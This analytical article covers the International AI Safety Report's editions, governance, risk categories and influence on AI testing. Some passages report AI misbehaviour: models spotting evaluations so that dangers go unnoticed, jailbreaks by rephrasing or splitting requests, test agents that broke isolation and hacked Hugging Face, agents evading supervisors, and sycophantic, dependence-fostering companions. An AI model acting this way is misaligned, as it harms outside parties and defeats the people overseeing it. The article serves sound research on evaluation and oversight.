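# The International AI Safety Report's Risk Categories and Their Influence on What Gets Tested

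## What the report is and who writes it

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of scientific research on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it can cause, and how to reduce that harm. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, chairs it. The UK government commissioned the series at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Over a hundred experts contributed to the second full edition, which appeared in February 2026. The report sorts risks into malicious use (someone intends to cause harm), malfunctions (the system fails and causes harm nobody intended) and systemic risks (harm results from widespread deployment across society and the economy).

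Governments and AI companies test AI systems for dangers, but they cannot test for everything. Testing whether a system can help with biological weapons requires biologists, and testing whether it can help with hacking requires security specialists, so they have to decide which tests to fund first. The report is prominent, but it is hard to establish whether it has affected those decisions.

### The basic terms of testing

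Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the second full edition, use "general-purpose AI" to mean AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The most familiar examples are the language models behind chatbots. The term also covers image and video generators and AI agents, which are systems that act with limited human oversight. They include AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt it to many problems. An ordinary spam filter, which has one fixed function, would not qualify.

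A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause harm. The tester sets a task, lets the model work on it and counts the successes. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues mention, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, meaning flaws an attacker could use to break in. Finding flaws is a step in an attack, but defenders also do it to repair them, and the score doesn't measure how the agent would fare against a company that watches its network. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. They also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and when they do, a dangerous capability may go unnoticed.

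In red-teaming, testers play the attacker. They try to get a model to answer requests its developer has trained it to refuse, such as requests for weapon instructions. They may rephrase the request or break it into smaller steps, and Bengio and colleagues note that both tricks still sometimes work. A capability evaluation mainly measures what the model can do, whereas this kind of red-teaming tests whether the safeguards hold, though in practice the two overlap.

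AI safety institutes are state-backed bodies that test advanced AI. The UK government (2023) launched one at the Bletchley summit and has since renamed it the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its US counterpart is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers also run their own tests, and the results can change what they do. In 2025, several companies released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out, based on their tests, that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A company can only find such a danger if it tests for it. An institute's or developer's testing agenda is the set of risk domains (subjects such as cyberattacks or biological weapons) it chooses to test and the effort it gives to each.

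### The commission and the editions

The mandate dates from 2 November 2023, the second day of the summit. In the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), 29 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the time. They wanted the report to summarize the best existing research, without adding new material, and to identify research priorities. It would "help to inform" international and domestic policy but make no policy or regulatory recommendations.

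In that statement, the governments did not ask for advice on what to test. Their closest request was for research priorities. On the same day, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the countries and industry leaders at Bletchley agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models against "critical national security, safety and societal risks". So the governments started the official testing effort alongside the report, without waiting for the report first.

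The rules for the work followed in February 2024. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the process should be open and publicly known, subject to government confidentiality and security, and the writers should aim to comprehensively cover the capabilities and risks of the systems in scope. The UK government named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as one of its models.

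An interim edition came out in May 2024, the same month as the next summit, in Seoul. In *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) counted 75 contributing experts and described the text as only the beginning of a journey. The UK government (2025) published the first full edition on 29 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who are in charge of the report, argued in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a single annual report could not keep up with the field. They published a shorter First Key Update in October 2025. In AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio called it a bridge to the next full edition. A Second Key Update, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November; the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources'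 *Second key update* (2025) describes it as the second of two. The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026 (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026), in time for the AI Impact Summit in India. It covers a narrower range of risks than the first.

Even with the updates, the report will often lag behind what testers know about the newest systems. The February 2026 edition draws on evidence published before December 2025, while an institute or developer that tests a model before release knows its own results long before anyone outside can summarise them.

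The International AI Safety Report is separate from the report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, though the two are easy to confuse. The UN (2026) released the panel's preliminary report on 1 July, and the first comprehensive report is due in 2027. Bengio co-chairs that panel too, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, a Reuters article, but the panel is a separate body with its own members.

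### Who decides the content

Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers of the 2026 edition, heading a team of more than 30 people, most of them from universities, think tanks and research organisations. Bengio and colleagues state that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content and that the Chair has ultimate responsibility for it.

In the first of two review rounds, outside specialists read early drafts in their own subjects. A consolidated draft then goes to senior researchers, the Expert Advisory Panel, and representatives of industry and civil society. The writers consider the comments and adopt them "where appropriate". The published procedure gives no reviewer a veto. The industry reviewers in 2026 included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose models and tests the report discusses.

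The Expert Advisory Panel is the formal link to governments. For 2026, 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each had a nominee on it. The United States did not, although Saif M. Khan of the US Department of Commerce had sat on the panel in 2024. Some members are university researchers and others are serving officials; the British member in 2024 was the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. Bengio and colleagues write that the panel "provided technical feedback only". This may understate its part in the early work, including the choice of which risks to cover, since Bengio thanked the panel in 2024 for "initially shaping the report's scope", which it did before commenting on the full draft.

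Panel members' second task is to "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries", according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice (2025) on its membership. This is at least one way the findings could reach people who plan tests, although the notice records only an intention and gives no results.

UK AISI hosts the secretariat, together with staff at Mila, the AI research institute in Quebec. The UK government describes this as operational support and has agreed to provide it until the participating countries settle on a long-term international home. Bengio wrote in 2024 that the government had agreed to give the scientists complete independence. The published record contains no evidence that the secretariat decides what goes in the report. Still, the arrangement puts a body that tests AI models in daily contact with the people who summarise the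 research on such tests, and each can influence the other's ideas.

### What consensus means here

Governments have not endorsed the report's text, although the word "consensus" can suggest that they have. Bengio and colleagues state in a disclaimer that the 2026 edition does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any individual contributor, or any government that supported the work. A country that nominates a panel member has agreed to take part in a review, and its ministers remain free to reject all of its conclusions.

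In this series, consensus means a synthesis that the writers regard as a fair account of the evidence, with disagreements on record. The UK government promises that "areas of uncertainty, consensus or dissent are highlighted". "We continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major," the contributors wrote in the interim edition, which has a section headed "Differing views". Bengio reported there that some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress by far the most likely course, while others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely. The 2026 edition likewise leaves a dispute about employment open. Some economists expect new jobs to offset the losses, while others think that widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages.

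A proposal for the UN panel shows how much this differs from political approval. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that, to secure "political buy-in", an Advisory Council should be able to amend the panel's reports by a two-thirds vote on each change. The council would then approve the final text, by consensus if possible and by two-thirds if necessary. Bengio's writers face no such vote, so they can describe a risk that a government would rather leave out. But no government has committed itself to their description, and a testing institute need only consider it.

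### What would show an influence on testing

If an institute starts testing models for a danger a few months after an edition of the report describes it, three things would have to be true before one could credit the report for the testing.

The report must have come before the institute's decision to test. That decision may lie well before the first published result, because a serious test takes time to build. The publication date of an edition is not a sharp boundary either, because reviewers see a draft before the public does. A company that reviewed the consolidated draft could in principle have acted on it before the launch.

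There must also be a link between the report and the decision. For example, a panel member might have briefed the officials who set the budget, or the institute's work plan might cite the report as a reason for a new project. Without such a link, the decision could have followed the report by coincidence.

Finally, without the report, the tests would have covered another subject, happened later or been smaller. This condition is the hardest to meet because the report's mandate is to summarise published research, and a tester who follows the same literature could arrive at the same agenda without opening the report. The report's contributors and the testers also overlap. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was a senior adviser on the interim edition before he joined the US AI Safety Institute, and the UK institute was among the organisations that the secretariat thanked for comments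 and support. If biological weapons are prominent in both the report and a testing agenda, the reason may simply be that both drew on the same researchers.

Evidence on this last condition has to come from comparisons or unusually frank records. It would help to find a risk domain that testers had neglected until an edition drew attention to it, or an official who said at the time that a programme had changed course because of the report. Comparing editions would also help. If the report influences testing, tests for the risks that the 2026 edition dropped should become rarer, unless there are other reasons to continue them.

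Citations are much easier to collect, but they are evidence only of whether the report influenced the decision, and weak evidence even of that. A citation makes it likely that somebody who worked on a document knew of the report, but it doesn't show that the person who chose the tests had read it before choosing. Officials may cite a prominent international review to lend authority to a decision they have already made, or because a colleague asked for a reference in the final draft. A missing citation is also weak evidence that the report had no influence. Panel members can pass on a finding in conversation, and UK AISI staff would know of the report without citing it because its secretariat works in their institute.

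## The three categories of risk and how they divide cases

The report's three risk categories, malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, have kept the same names since the interim edition of May 2024. Their boundaries matter when comparing the report with a testing agenda, because each test has to be matched to a risk. In the 2026 edition, malicious use, which Bengio and colleagues also call misuse, requires that people "deliberately use AI systems to cause harm". Malfunctions include systems that "behave in unexpected and harmful ways" as well as systems that simply fail. Systemic risks depend on wide deployment.

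### Sorting by mechanism

The categories divide risks by how the harm comes about, regardless of how severe it is or who suffers it.

When a scammer clones the voice of somebody's daughter and phones to ask for money, the software works as it should and the harm comes from the scammer's intent, so this is malicious use. As an example of a malfunction, Bengio describes lawyers who started using the language model GPT-4 after it scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. The model made unintended errors, such as inaccurate legal citations, and the lawyers faced severe professional consequences. A systemic risk requires neither bad intent nor a fault. Bengio and colleagues report some signs of declining demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing. In this case, young writers suffer only because so many employers buy writing tools that work well.

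One can sort most cases by asking whether somebody meant to do harm and, if not, whether the system did something that its developer or user did not want. If both answers are no and the harm depends on wide use, the risk is systemic. Bengio and colleagues write that the categories are "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive" and that risks may cut across several of them. They also warn that including a risk does not imply that it is likely, severe, or in need of policy action, so a tester cannot use the categories as a list of priorities.

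The categories sometimes overlap in the interim edition. Bengio warns that a bug in a widely used system could cause simultaneous failures across finance or healthcare, and he lists this under systemic risks, although the bug is a malfunction. He also mentions coding assistants that inadvertently introduce security flaws into software. This example appears in the section on cyber offence, under malicious use, although the programmers who use these assistants mean no harm.

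### Earlier divisions

In 2019, most writers on the subject divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in an unintended way. They wanted analysts to look also at structure, the environment and incentives that surround people's decisions. Their example was the European railway network before the First World War. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one interpretation, which historians still debate, this helped to bring on the war.

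Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the three categories by asking what would have to change to prevent the harm. For misuse, it is a malicious person's motives or access to the technology. For an accident, it is an engineer's competence or caution. When the cause is structural, changing any one person's behaviour has little effect on the risk. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. They presented structure as a perspective to add to the other two, and the same event can be both an accident and the product of bad incentives.

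The resemblance to the report's categories is obvious, but Bengio credits no earlier scheme when introducing them in the interim edition, and neither do Bengio and colleagues in the 2026 edition. By contrast, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an online essay that Jess Whittlestone helped to write, states that most of its points draw directly on Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Dafoe informally reviewed the 2026 edition, but by then the categories had been in print for more than a year.

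A closer precedent is *Governing General Purpose AI* (Maham and Küspert, 2023), a policy brief for the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. It mapped "unreliability, misuse and systemic risks" ten months before the interim edition, and its last category has the same name as the report's. According to the journal article *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, the brief's systemic risks stem from the few powerful actors who drive the technology, and include the centralisation of power and the disruption of society.

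In October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, the UK government published a discussion paper that pointed to misuse, social harms and loss of control. Bengio was on the expert panel that reviewed it, as were Paul Christiano, John McDermid and Arvind Narayanan, who all became senior advisers on the interim edition. The paper also has a section headed "Cross cutting risk factors", a term Bengio used in 2024. It is probably the nearest ancestor of the report's scheme, although the only evidence is the shared people and the shared heading.

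In the interim edition, Bengio placed loss of control under malfunctions, next to ordinary errors. The UK paper had given it a separate heading, and it had its own discussion at Bletchley, as the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) record. The malfunctions category now includes both an invented legal citation and an AI agent that evades its supervisors, though a tester would need very different methods to look for them.

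### Cross-cutting risk factors

The interim edition defines "risk" as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. It also lists seven technical and four societal cross-cutting risk factors, which are conditions that each contribute to several risks. The technical factors include developers' poor understanding of how their models work internally, the speed at which a faulty system can reach very large numbers of users, and the effort to build agents that need less human oversight. The societal factors include competition for market share, which may leave developers with little incentive to invest in safety, and regulators' difficulty in keeping pace.

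Agents are the clearest case for a separate list. An agent that works through a long task alone can automate a criminal's workflow. It can also make mistakes with no human there to catch them, and its autonomy is relevant to loss of control. If the International AI Safety Report had listed autonomy only under malicious use, readers would have missed its role in malfunctions.

A fatal 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving car, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss, shows how a risk factor differs from a risk. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering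 cutting their unit. A self-driving system is too specialised to count as general-purpose AI, but the interim edition's terms fit the case well. The crash would be a malfunction, since a table that Bengio reproduces includes "missing safety features" among the ways a product can fail. The competitive pressure would be a societal risk factor.

What Zwetsloot and Dafoe called "structure" appears in two places in the interim edition. The edition lists the influence of competition and other incentives on AI among the risk factors, and the influence of AI on society under systemic risks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples of AI's influence on society were monopolies, lost jobs and the erosion of privacy.

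The 2026 edition has no separate section on cross-cutting risk factors. It discusses similar conditions, such as the pressure to put speed before risk management, as challenges for people who manage risks. This makes little difference to testers. They can measure how long an agent works without help, but testing a model can't measure the competition its developer faces.

### Four hard cases

A single case can fit two categories. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to refuse requests for malware, but a criminal gets it to write some by breaking the request into harmless-looking pieces. This is malicious use, because the criminal intends harm. It is also a product failure, because a safeguard has failed and the table in the interim edition lists "failure under adversarial attacks" among product failures.

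If the case is treated as malicious use, it calls for an uplift study, which Bengio describes as a test of how much more competent people are at a harmful task with an AI system than without it. Testers could give the same task to two groups of similar skill, letting one use the model and the other only the internet. If both groups do equally well, the model has added little, even if its answers look alarming. The method is new, and in discussing such studies for biology, Bengio notes that it is uncertain whether statistical significance is a good measure of a model's risk, and difficult to set the point at which extra access to information becomes dangerous. If the same case is treated as a malfunction, it calls for red-teaming to see how easily the model's refusals can be bypassed. An uplift study cannot replace red-teaming, because how useful a model would be to attackers does not determine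 how reliably it refuses them.

In the second case, from July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened after the 2026 edition appeared, so the report does not classify the case itself. Under its definitions, the break-in was a malfunction, even though the report places cyberattacks under malicious use, because no person intended the harm. OpenAI had meant the agents to stay isolated and did not want them to harm an outside company. Whether the case was also a loss of control depends on how strictly one reads the term. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for scenarios with no clear path to regaining control, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it had traced the attack to them.

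An uplift study would miss this danger because it measures how much help a human attacker receives, and here there was no human attacker. The suitable test examines the system's own behaviour. Testers give an agent a task and a boundary, leave an opening that would let it finish the task more easily by crossing the boundary, and watch what it does. The result is less reliable if the agent recognises the test. Tests of hacking ability are also relevant, because Bengio names the ability to find and exploit software flaws among those that could disproportionately increase the risk of losing control. A good score on a hacking test is therefore evidence about both malicious use and malfunctions, and an outsider can't tell from the score alone which of them the tester had in mind.

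A companion chatbot, which simulates a friend or partner, is harder to classify when it fosters dependence. Bengio and colleagues report that companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small minority of whom show signs of growing lonelier and withdrawing from other people. This doesn't clearly fit malicious use, because the developer wants people to keep using the app, which is different from wanting to hurt them. It doesn't clearly fit malfunction either, because an app that keeps people talking works as designed. This leaves systemic risks, where Bengio and colleagues discuss companions as a risk to human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. They also discuss dependence under malicious use, in the section on manipulation, but note that it occurs unintentionally. If the chatbot encourages a user to do something dangerous, the case could also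 count as a malfunction.

Classifying the risks of AI companions as systemic suggests a field study of users. Bengio describes field testing as a way to detect and document risks in the environment where people will use a model. Researchers might follow companion users for several months and compare them with similar people who do not use the apps, or randomly assign different amounts of use. Random assignment better separates the effect of the app from the possibility that lonely people are more likely to download it. A typical laboratory study of persuasion is too short for this purpose because it measures people's beliefs before and after they read a text or have a conversation. Testers who classify the risk as a malfunction can work faster, using scripted conversations before release to check for sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to agree with its user regardless of the truth.

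A government's use of AI to entrench its power is hard to categorise because people may disagree about what counts as harm. If officials use a model to identify and intimidate anonymous critics, most readers would call it malicious use, but the officials may sincerely believe that they are protecting public order. Zwetsloot and Dafoe define misuse more broadly, as using AI "in an unethical manner", with malicious motives as the clearest case. Their definition would cover these officials whatever they believed. The risk can also be systemic. If AI systems gradually take over work that once required thousands of willing officials, those officials lose some of their ability to refuse, even if nobody planned it. The 2026 edition has no section on the subject, although India's minister for information technology mentions concentration of power in a foreword as one of the edition's themes.

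For the first version, testers could measure whether a model refuses to help with persecution and whether it can identify people from their writing style, a capability Bengio discusses in the interim edition. The second version depends on courts, elections and police forces, and testing the model reveals very little about them. This illustrates why Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought structural questions required social scientists and historians. A state-backed institute is also in an awkward position if it should be studying abuse by a state, perhaps its own.

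### Two senses of "systemic risk"

The EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, uses the term "systemic risk" differently from the International AI Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues explain in a footnote that the report's systemic risks result from wide deployment, whereas the Act refers to "risks of large-scale harm" from general-purpose models. The Act's definition is mostly about how large a harm could be, while the report's is about how the harm arises.

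*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) quotes the legal definition of systemic risk in full. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which includes the companies that build products on a model and the customers who use them. The definition does not exclude intentional harm.

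The International AI Safety Report and the EU AI Act use different tests to classify the risk from a model that helps a terrorist group make a biological weapon. The report classifies it as malicious use because of the group's intent, and would do so even if the weapon killed a million people. The Act's first test is whether the danger comes from the model's advanced capabilities, which it does if a weaker model could not have given the same help. An epidemic would also clearly harm public health, and the same capability could be present in every product built on the model. *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including the ways in which AI could lower the barriers to developing weapons, as quoted by Uuk and colleagues. There is therefore little doubt that the risk is systemic in the EU sense.

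The recital also mentions offensive cyber capabilities, problems of control, discrimination and disinformation, so much of what the report places under malicious use and malfunctions is systemic in the EU sense. Uuk and colleagues applied the Act's definition in a review of 86 academic documents and produced a taxonomy of 13 categories of systemic risk. These include control, warfare, the concentration of power and large effects on the labour market, the last of which the report also calls systemic. But a companion app built on a modest model could make many people dependent and still fall outside the EU sense, because the danger would not come from high-impact capabilities. The report's writers know the European usage well, since Carina Prunkl, a lead writer of the 2026 edition, co-authored the taxonomy.

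"Systemic risk" has an older use in finance, where it usually means, as Uuk and colleagues note, that interconnected failures could bring down an entire financial system. The interim edition's warning about a bug that disrupts many hospitals or banks at once comes closest to this meaning.

A developer that says it has assessed its model for systemic risks under EU law may have tested for help with weapons and hacking without looking at employment. The EU's code of practice for these developers concentrates on four systemic risks, as the EU defines the term. The phrase "systemic risks" in a compliance document therefore doesn't show that anyone has addressed the report's third category.

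### Objections to the division

Some critics of the older division into accidents and misuse think negligence doesn't fit properly into either category. A company may release a product knowing that it will probably hurt some people, even though it doesn't want to hurt them. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader took the post to mean that such negligence could account for much of the existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people do blame companies for accidents involving products they have released. For example, people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

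Shah's reply also applies to the report's word "malfunction", since one can say that a product failed and still hold its maker responsible. It helps less with companion apps, which may cause dependence without failing. Shah added that "structural" suggests to him a problem for which no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. If "systemic" suggests the same, it may draw attention away from the developer who decided to optimise an app for engagement.

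Loss of control is hard to assign to one category because it could come about through any of the three mechanisms. An agent might escape supervision through a fault in its training. Bengio also mentions economic pressure to hand over decisions to AI systems, which is closer to a systemic cause, and notes that some actors have stated an interest in building uncontrolled agents on purpose. Placing loss of control under malfunctions is defensible on practical grounds, because testers need to know whether the system stays within its limits, whatever the cause, and the methods for malfunctions are suited to that. However, testing the system alone does not measure how willing people are to give up control.

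The objection that matters most for evidence on testing is that the categories mix two criteria. Intent and failure are causes of an event, whereas wide deployment is partly about scale. A single fake video that ruins a politician's reputation is malicious use. If millions of fakes make people distrust all news, the intent behind each is the same, but the damage is to society as a whole. Bengio and colleagues discuss this loss of trust under malicious use, in their section on manipulation, but describe it as arising "at a systemic level". *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* similarly warns that a category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries.

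Overlap between the categories causes few problems in a review of research, because the writers can discuss a risk in one place and refer to it in another, as Bengio and colleagues often do. It causes more problems when someone counts how many tests address each category. A hacking test can go under malicious use, malfunctions or both, so two careful people could count the same tests and disagree about which category gets the most attention. Such counts are useful only if the people who make them state their rule for assigning doubtful cases.

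## Which risks each edition includes

The interim edition of May 2024 and the first full edition of January 2025 each have thirteen sections on individual risks. The second full edition, of February 2026, has eight. The table gives the headings from the contents pages of Bengio's interim edition, the edition that the UK government published in 2025, and the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues.

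| Category | Interim edition (May 2024) | First full edition (January 2025) | Second full edition (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
| Malicious use | Disinformation and manipulation of public opinion | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation |
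| Malicious use | Cyber offence | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks |
| Malicious use | Dual use science risks | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Risks from product functionality issues | Reliability issues | Reliability challenges |
| Malfunctions | Risks from bias and underrepresentation | Bias | No section |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Loss of control | Loss of control |
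| Systemic risks | Labour market risks | Labour market risks | Labour market impacts |
| Systemic risks | Global AI divide | Global AI R&D divide | No section |
| Systemic risks | Market concentration risks and single points of failure | Market concentration and single points of failure | No section |
| Systemic risks | Risks to the environment | Risks to the environment | No section |
| Systemic risks | Risks to privacy | Risks to privacy | No section |
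| Systemic risks | Copyright infringement | Risks of copyright infringement | No section |
| Systemic risks | No section | No section | Risks to human autonomy |
| **Number of risk sections** | **13** | **13** | **8** |

### What changed between editions

The first full edition kept all thirteen subjects from the interim edition but renamed some of them. It changed "Dual use science", meaning research that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends, to "Biological and chemical attacks", a narrower title that is easier to design test tasks for. It also added a section on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. The table omits this section because it covers how open release affects the other risks. The 2026 edition moved the subject to the chapter on risk management.

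The large change came in 2026, when six sections disappeared and one arrived. Going by the page numbers in the contents, the six had filled about 38 of the 87 pages that the 2025 edition gave to its thirteen risks. Malicious use takes up about 26 pages in both full editions, but because the other categories shrank, its share of the pages rose from 30% to about half. The share of systemic risks fell from 45% to just under a quarter. (The two editions have different layouts, so the shares are a better guide than the page counts.)

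The new section, on human autonomy, covers more than the companion apps discussed earlier. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny.

The 2026 edition still mentions some of the dropped subjects, but for a different purpose. Bengio and colleagues report a projection that AI computation would need about as much electricity as Austria or Finland by 2026, and an expert forecast that AI would take 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. They use these figures in the chapter on capabilities to discuss whether a power shortage will slow AI development, which they think is unlikely this decade. The effect on the climate is a separate question, which the 2025 edition covered under environmental risks. The 2026 edition also mentions that AI systems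 do worse in languages that are rare in the training data, and that adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These facts would have belonged in the former sections on bias and the global divide.

The contents pages are good evidence of which risks the writers chose to include, but not of why testers chose their subjects. Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control appear in every edition, so there is no edition without them for comparison. Testing could also influence the report, since some of the evidence on biological risks in the 2026 edition comes from developers' own tests.

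Of the six dropped subjects, bias is probably the best for checking whether tests became rarer after February 2026, because a tester can measure it in the model itself, for example by submitting the same job application under different names. Eight months is a short time to look for a decline, though.

### The stated reasons for the narrower scope

The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", which Bengio and colleagues define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. In his foreword, Bengio writes that the narrowing followed "extensive consultation", but he does not say who took part or what they asked for. He argues that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high. The introduction connects this to an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may choose measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society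 exposed. Bengio and colleagues also wanted to complement broader assessments, such as the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

The third edition cites the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the 2023 summit, to support its narrower scope. In the declaration, governments emphasised safety risks at the frontier of AI, including misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity, but they also recognised broader effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The declaration is compatible with a narrow report but does not require one, since the two earlier editions arose from the same summit and covered thirteen risks.

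The First Key Update of October 2025 set a precedent for this narrowing. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, introduced it as a report on the areas that had changed most since January and singled out biological risks, cyber security and the oversight of AI systems as challenges. An update concentrates on recent changes, so this selection does not prove that the writers had already decided to drop the other subjects.

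The frontier criterion explains some of the 2026 edition's choices better than others. The edition still includes deepfake pornography, although Bengio and colleagues note that many of the tools are free or cheap and require no technical expertise. Its inclusion could be defended on the grounds that newer image generators make fakes harder to recognise, but it fits poorly with the stated reason for focusing on emerging risks, which is that the evidence dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is thinnest. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on harms from AI-generated media as robust. The edition leaves out environmental impact, which has a fair claim to be a frontier risk. It projects that, on current trends, the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power, and these runs produce the most capable models.

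A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of other risks the 2025 edition covered. It does not mention the global divide or market concentration, so the general explanation is the only one given for those two.

### The UN panel and its preliminary report

The UN General Assembly established the panel in 2025. The UN says its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution. Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Several other members have worked on the International AI Safety Report. Hoda Heidari was in the writing group for the first two editions, and Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel for both. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf were senior advisers on the 2026 edition.

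In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) arranges its findings in seven domains:

- AI science, advances and trajectories
- Societal applications in science, health, education and agriculture
- Economic implications
- Security, systems and environmental implications
- Human rights, information and democracy
- Cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
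- Management, governance and reliability

The panel covers benefits as well as risks, while the safety report does not try to cover benefits comprehensively. For instance, the panel describes how AI helped screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. It attributes the success partly to an existing care network that could provide follow-up treatment.

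The panel discusses at length several subjects that the safety report dropped. It reports that a single company holds at least 80% of the world market at some steps in the supply chain for advanced AI, including the design of AI chips. The United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. The panel treats this concentration as both a market power issue and a risk to democracy, because it could help authoritarian rulers. The panel also regards AI surveillance as a threat to the right to privacy.

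The panel pays particular attention to language in its discussion of bias. Machine translation into Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has translated "smallpox" as "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides". A standard test in English would not detect such errors. The panel concludes that AI systems are not ready for high-stakes settings unless somebody has adapted and tested them for the relevant language and culture.

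The panel gives other subjects less attention. It lists the environment once among the key points on security, systems and the environment, and once among evidence gaps, where it notes that standardised measurement is lacking. The 2025 safety report covered the environment in about eleven pages. The panel mentions copyright only in passing, for example as one of several bodies of law that may have to adapt.

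The General Assembly confined the panel's work to the non-military domain, so the panel leaves out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. It does consider non-state groups, and finds that AI is gradually lowering the expertise they need to develop biological agents, though the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also draws on the safety report, which it is supposed to complement. It cites the 2026 edition when it warns that, without rigorous independent assessment, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill", and again on the evidence dilemma. Agreement between the two bodies on such points should not count as two independent findings, especially as they share a chair and several experts.

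Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI express broad agreement with the findings of its *Preliminary Report*, but none has to endorse every point. They completed the text in time for a UN meeting of governments on AI governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The next annual report will inform a second meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the *Preliminary Report*.

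### Arguments about the scope

In the summary of the interim edition, Bengio writes that researchers debate the likelihood of large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control. Their views often differ because they have different expectations about how fast AI will advance, what society will do to limit the risks, and whether those steps will work. These disagreements indirectly affect which risks to include, because someone who expects society to contain the most extreme dangers in time has good reason to want more pages on harms that are already happening. The interim edition also has a section on "Differing views", and in the foreword Bengio acknowledges that this first attempt had no doubt missed some perspectives and evidence.

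*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) is an outside response to the report from the perspective of system safety, an engineering tradition that looks for the causes of accidents in organisations and rules as well as in technology. It describes the main conclusions of the 2025 edition, the first full one, as "quite comprehensive" and lists all six of its systemic risks, five of which no longer had their own sections a year later. The complaint in the paper's title is that the field approaches safety too technically. A longer list of risks would not resolve that complaint, but removing most of the societal risks does not help either.

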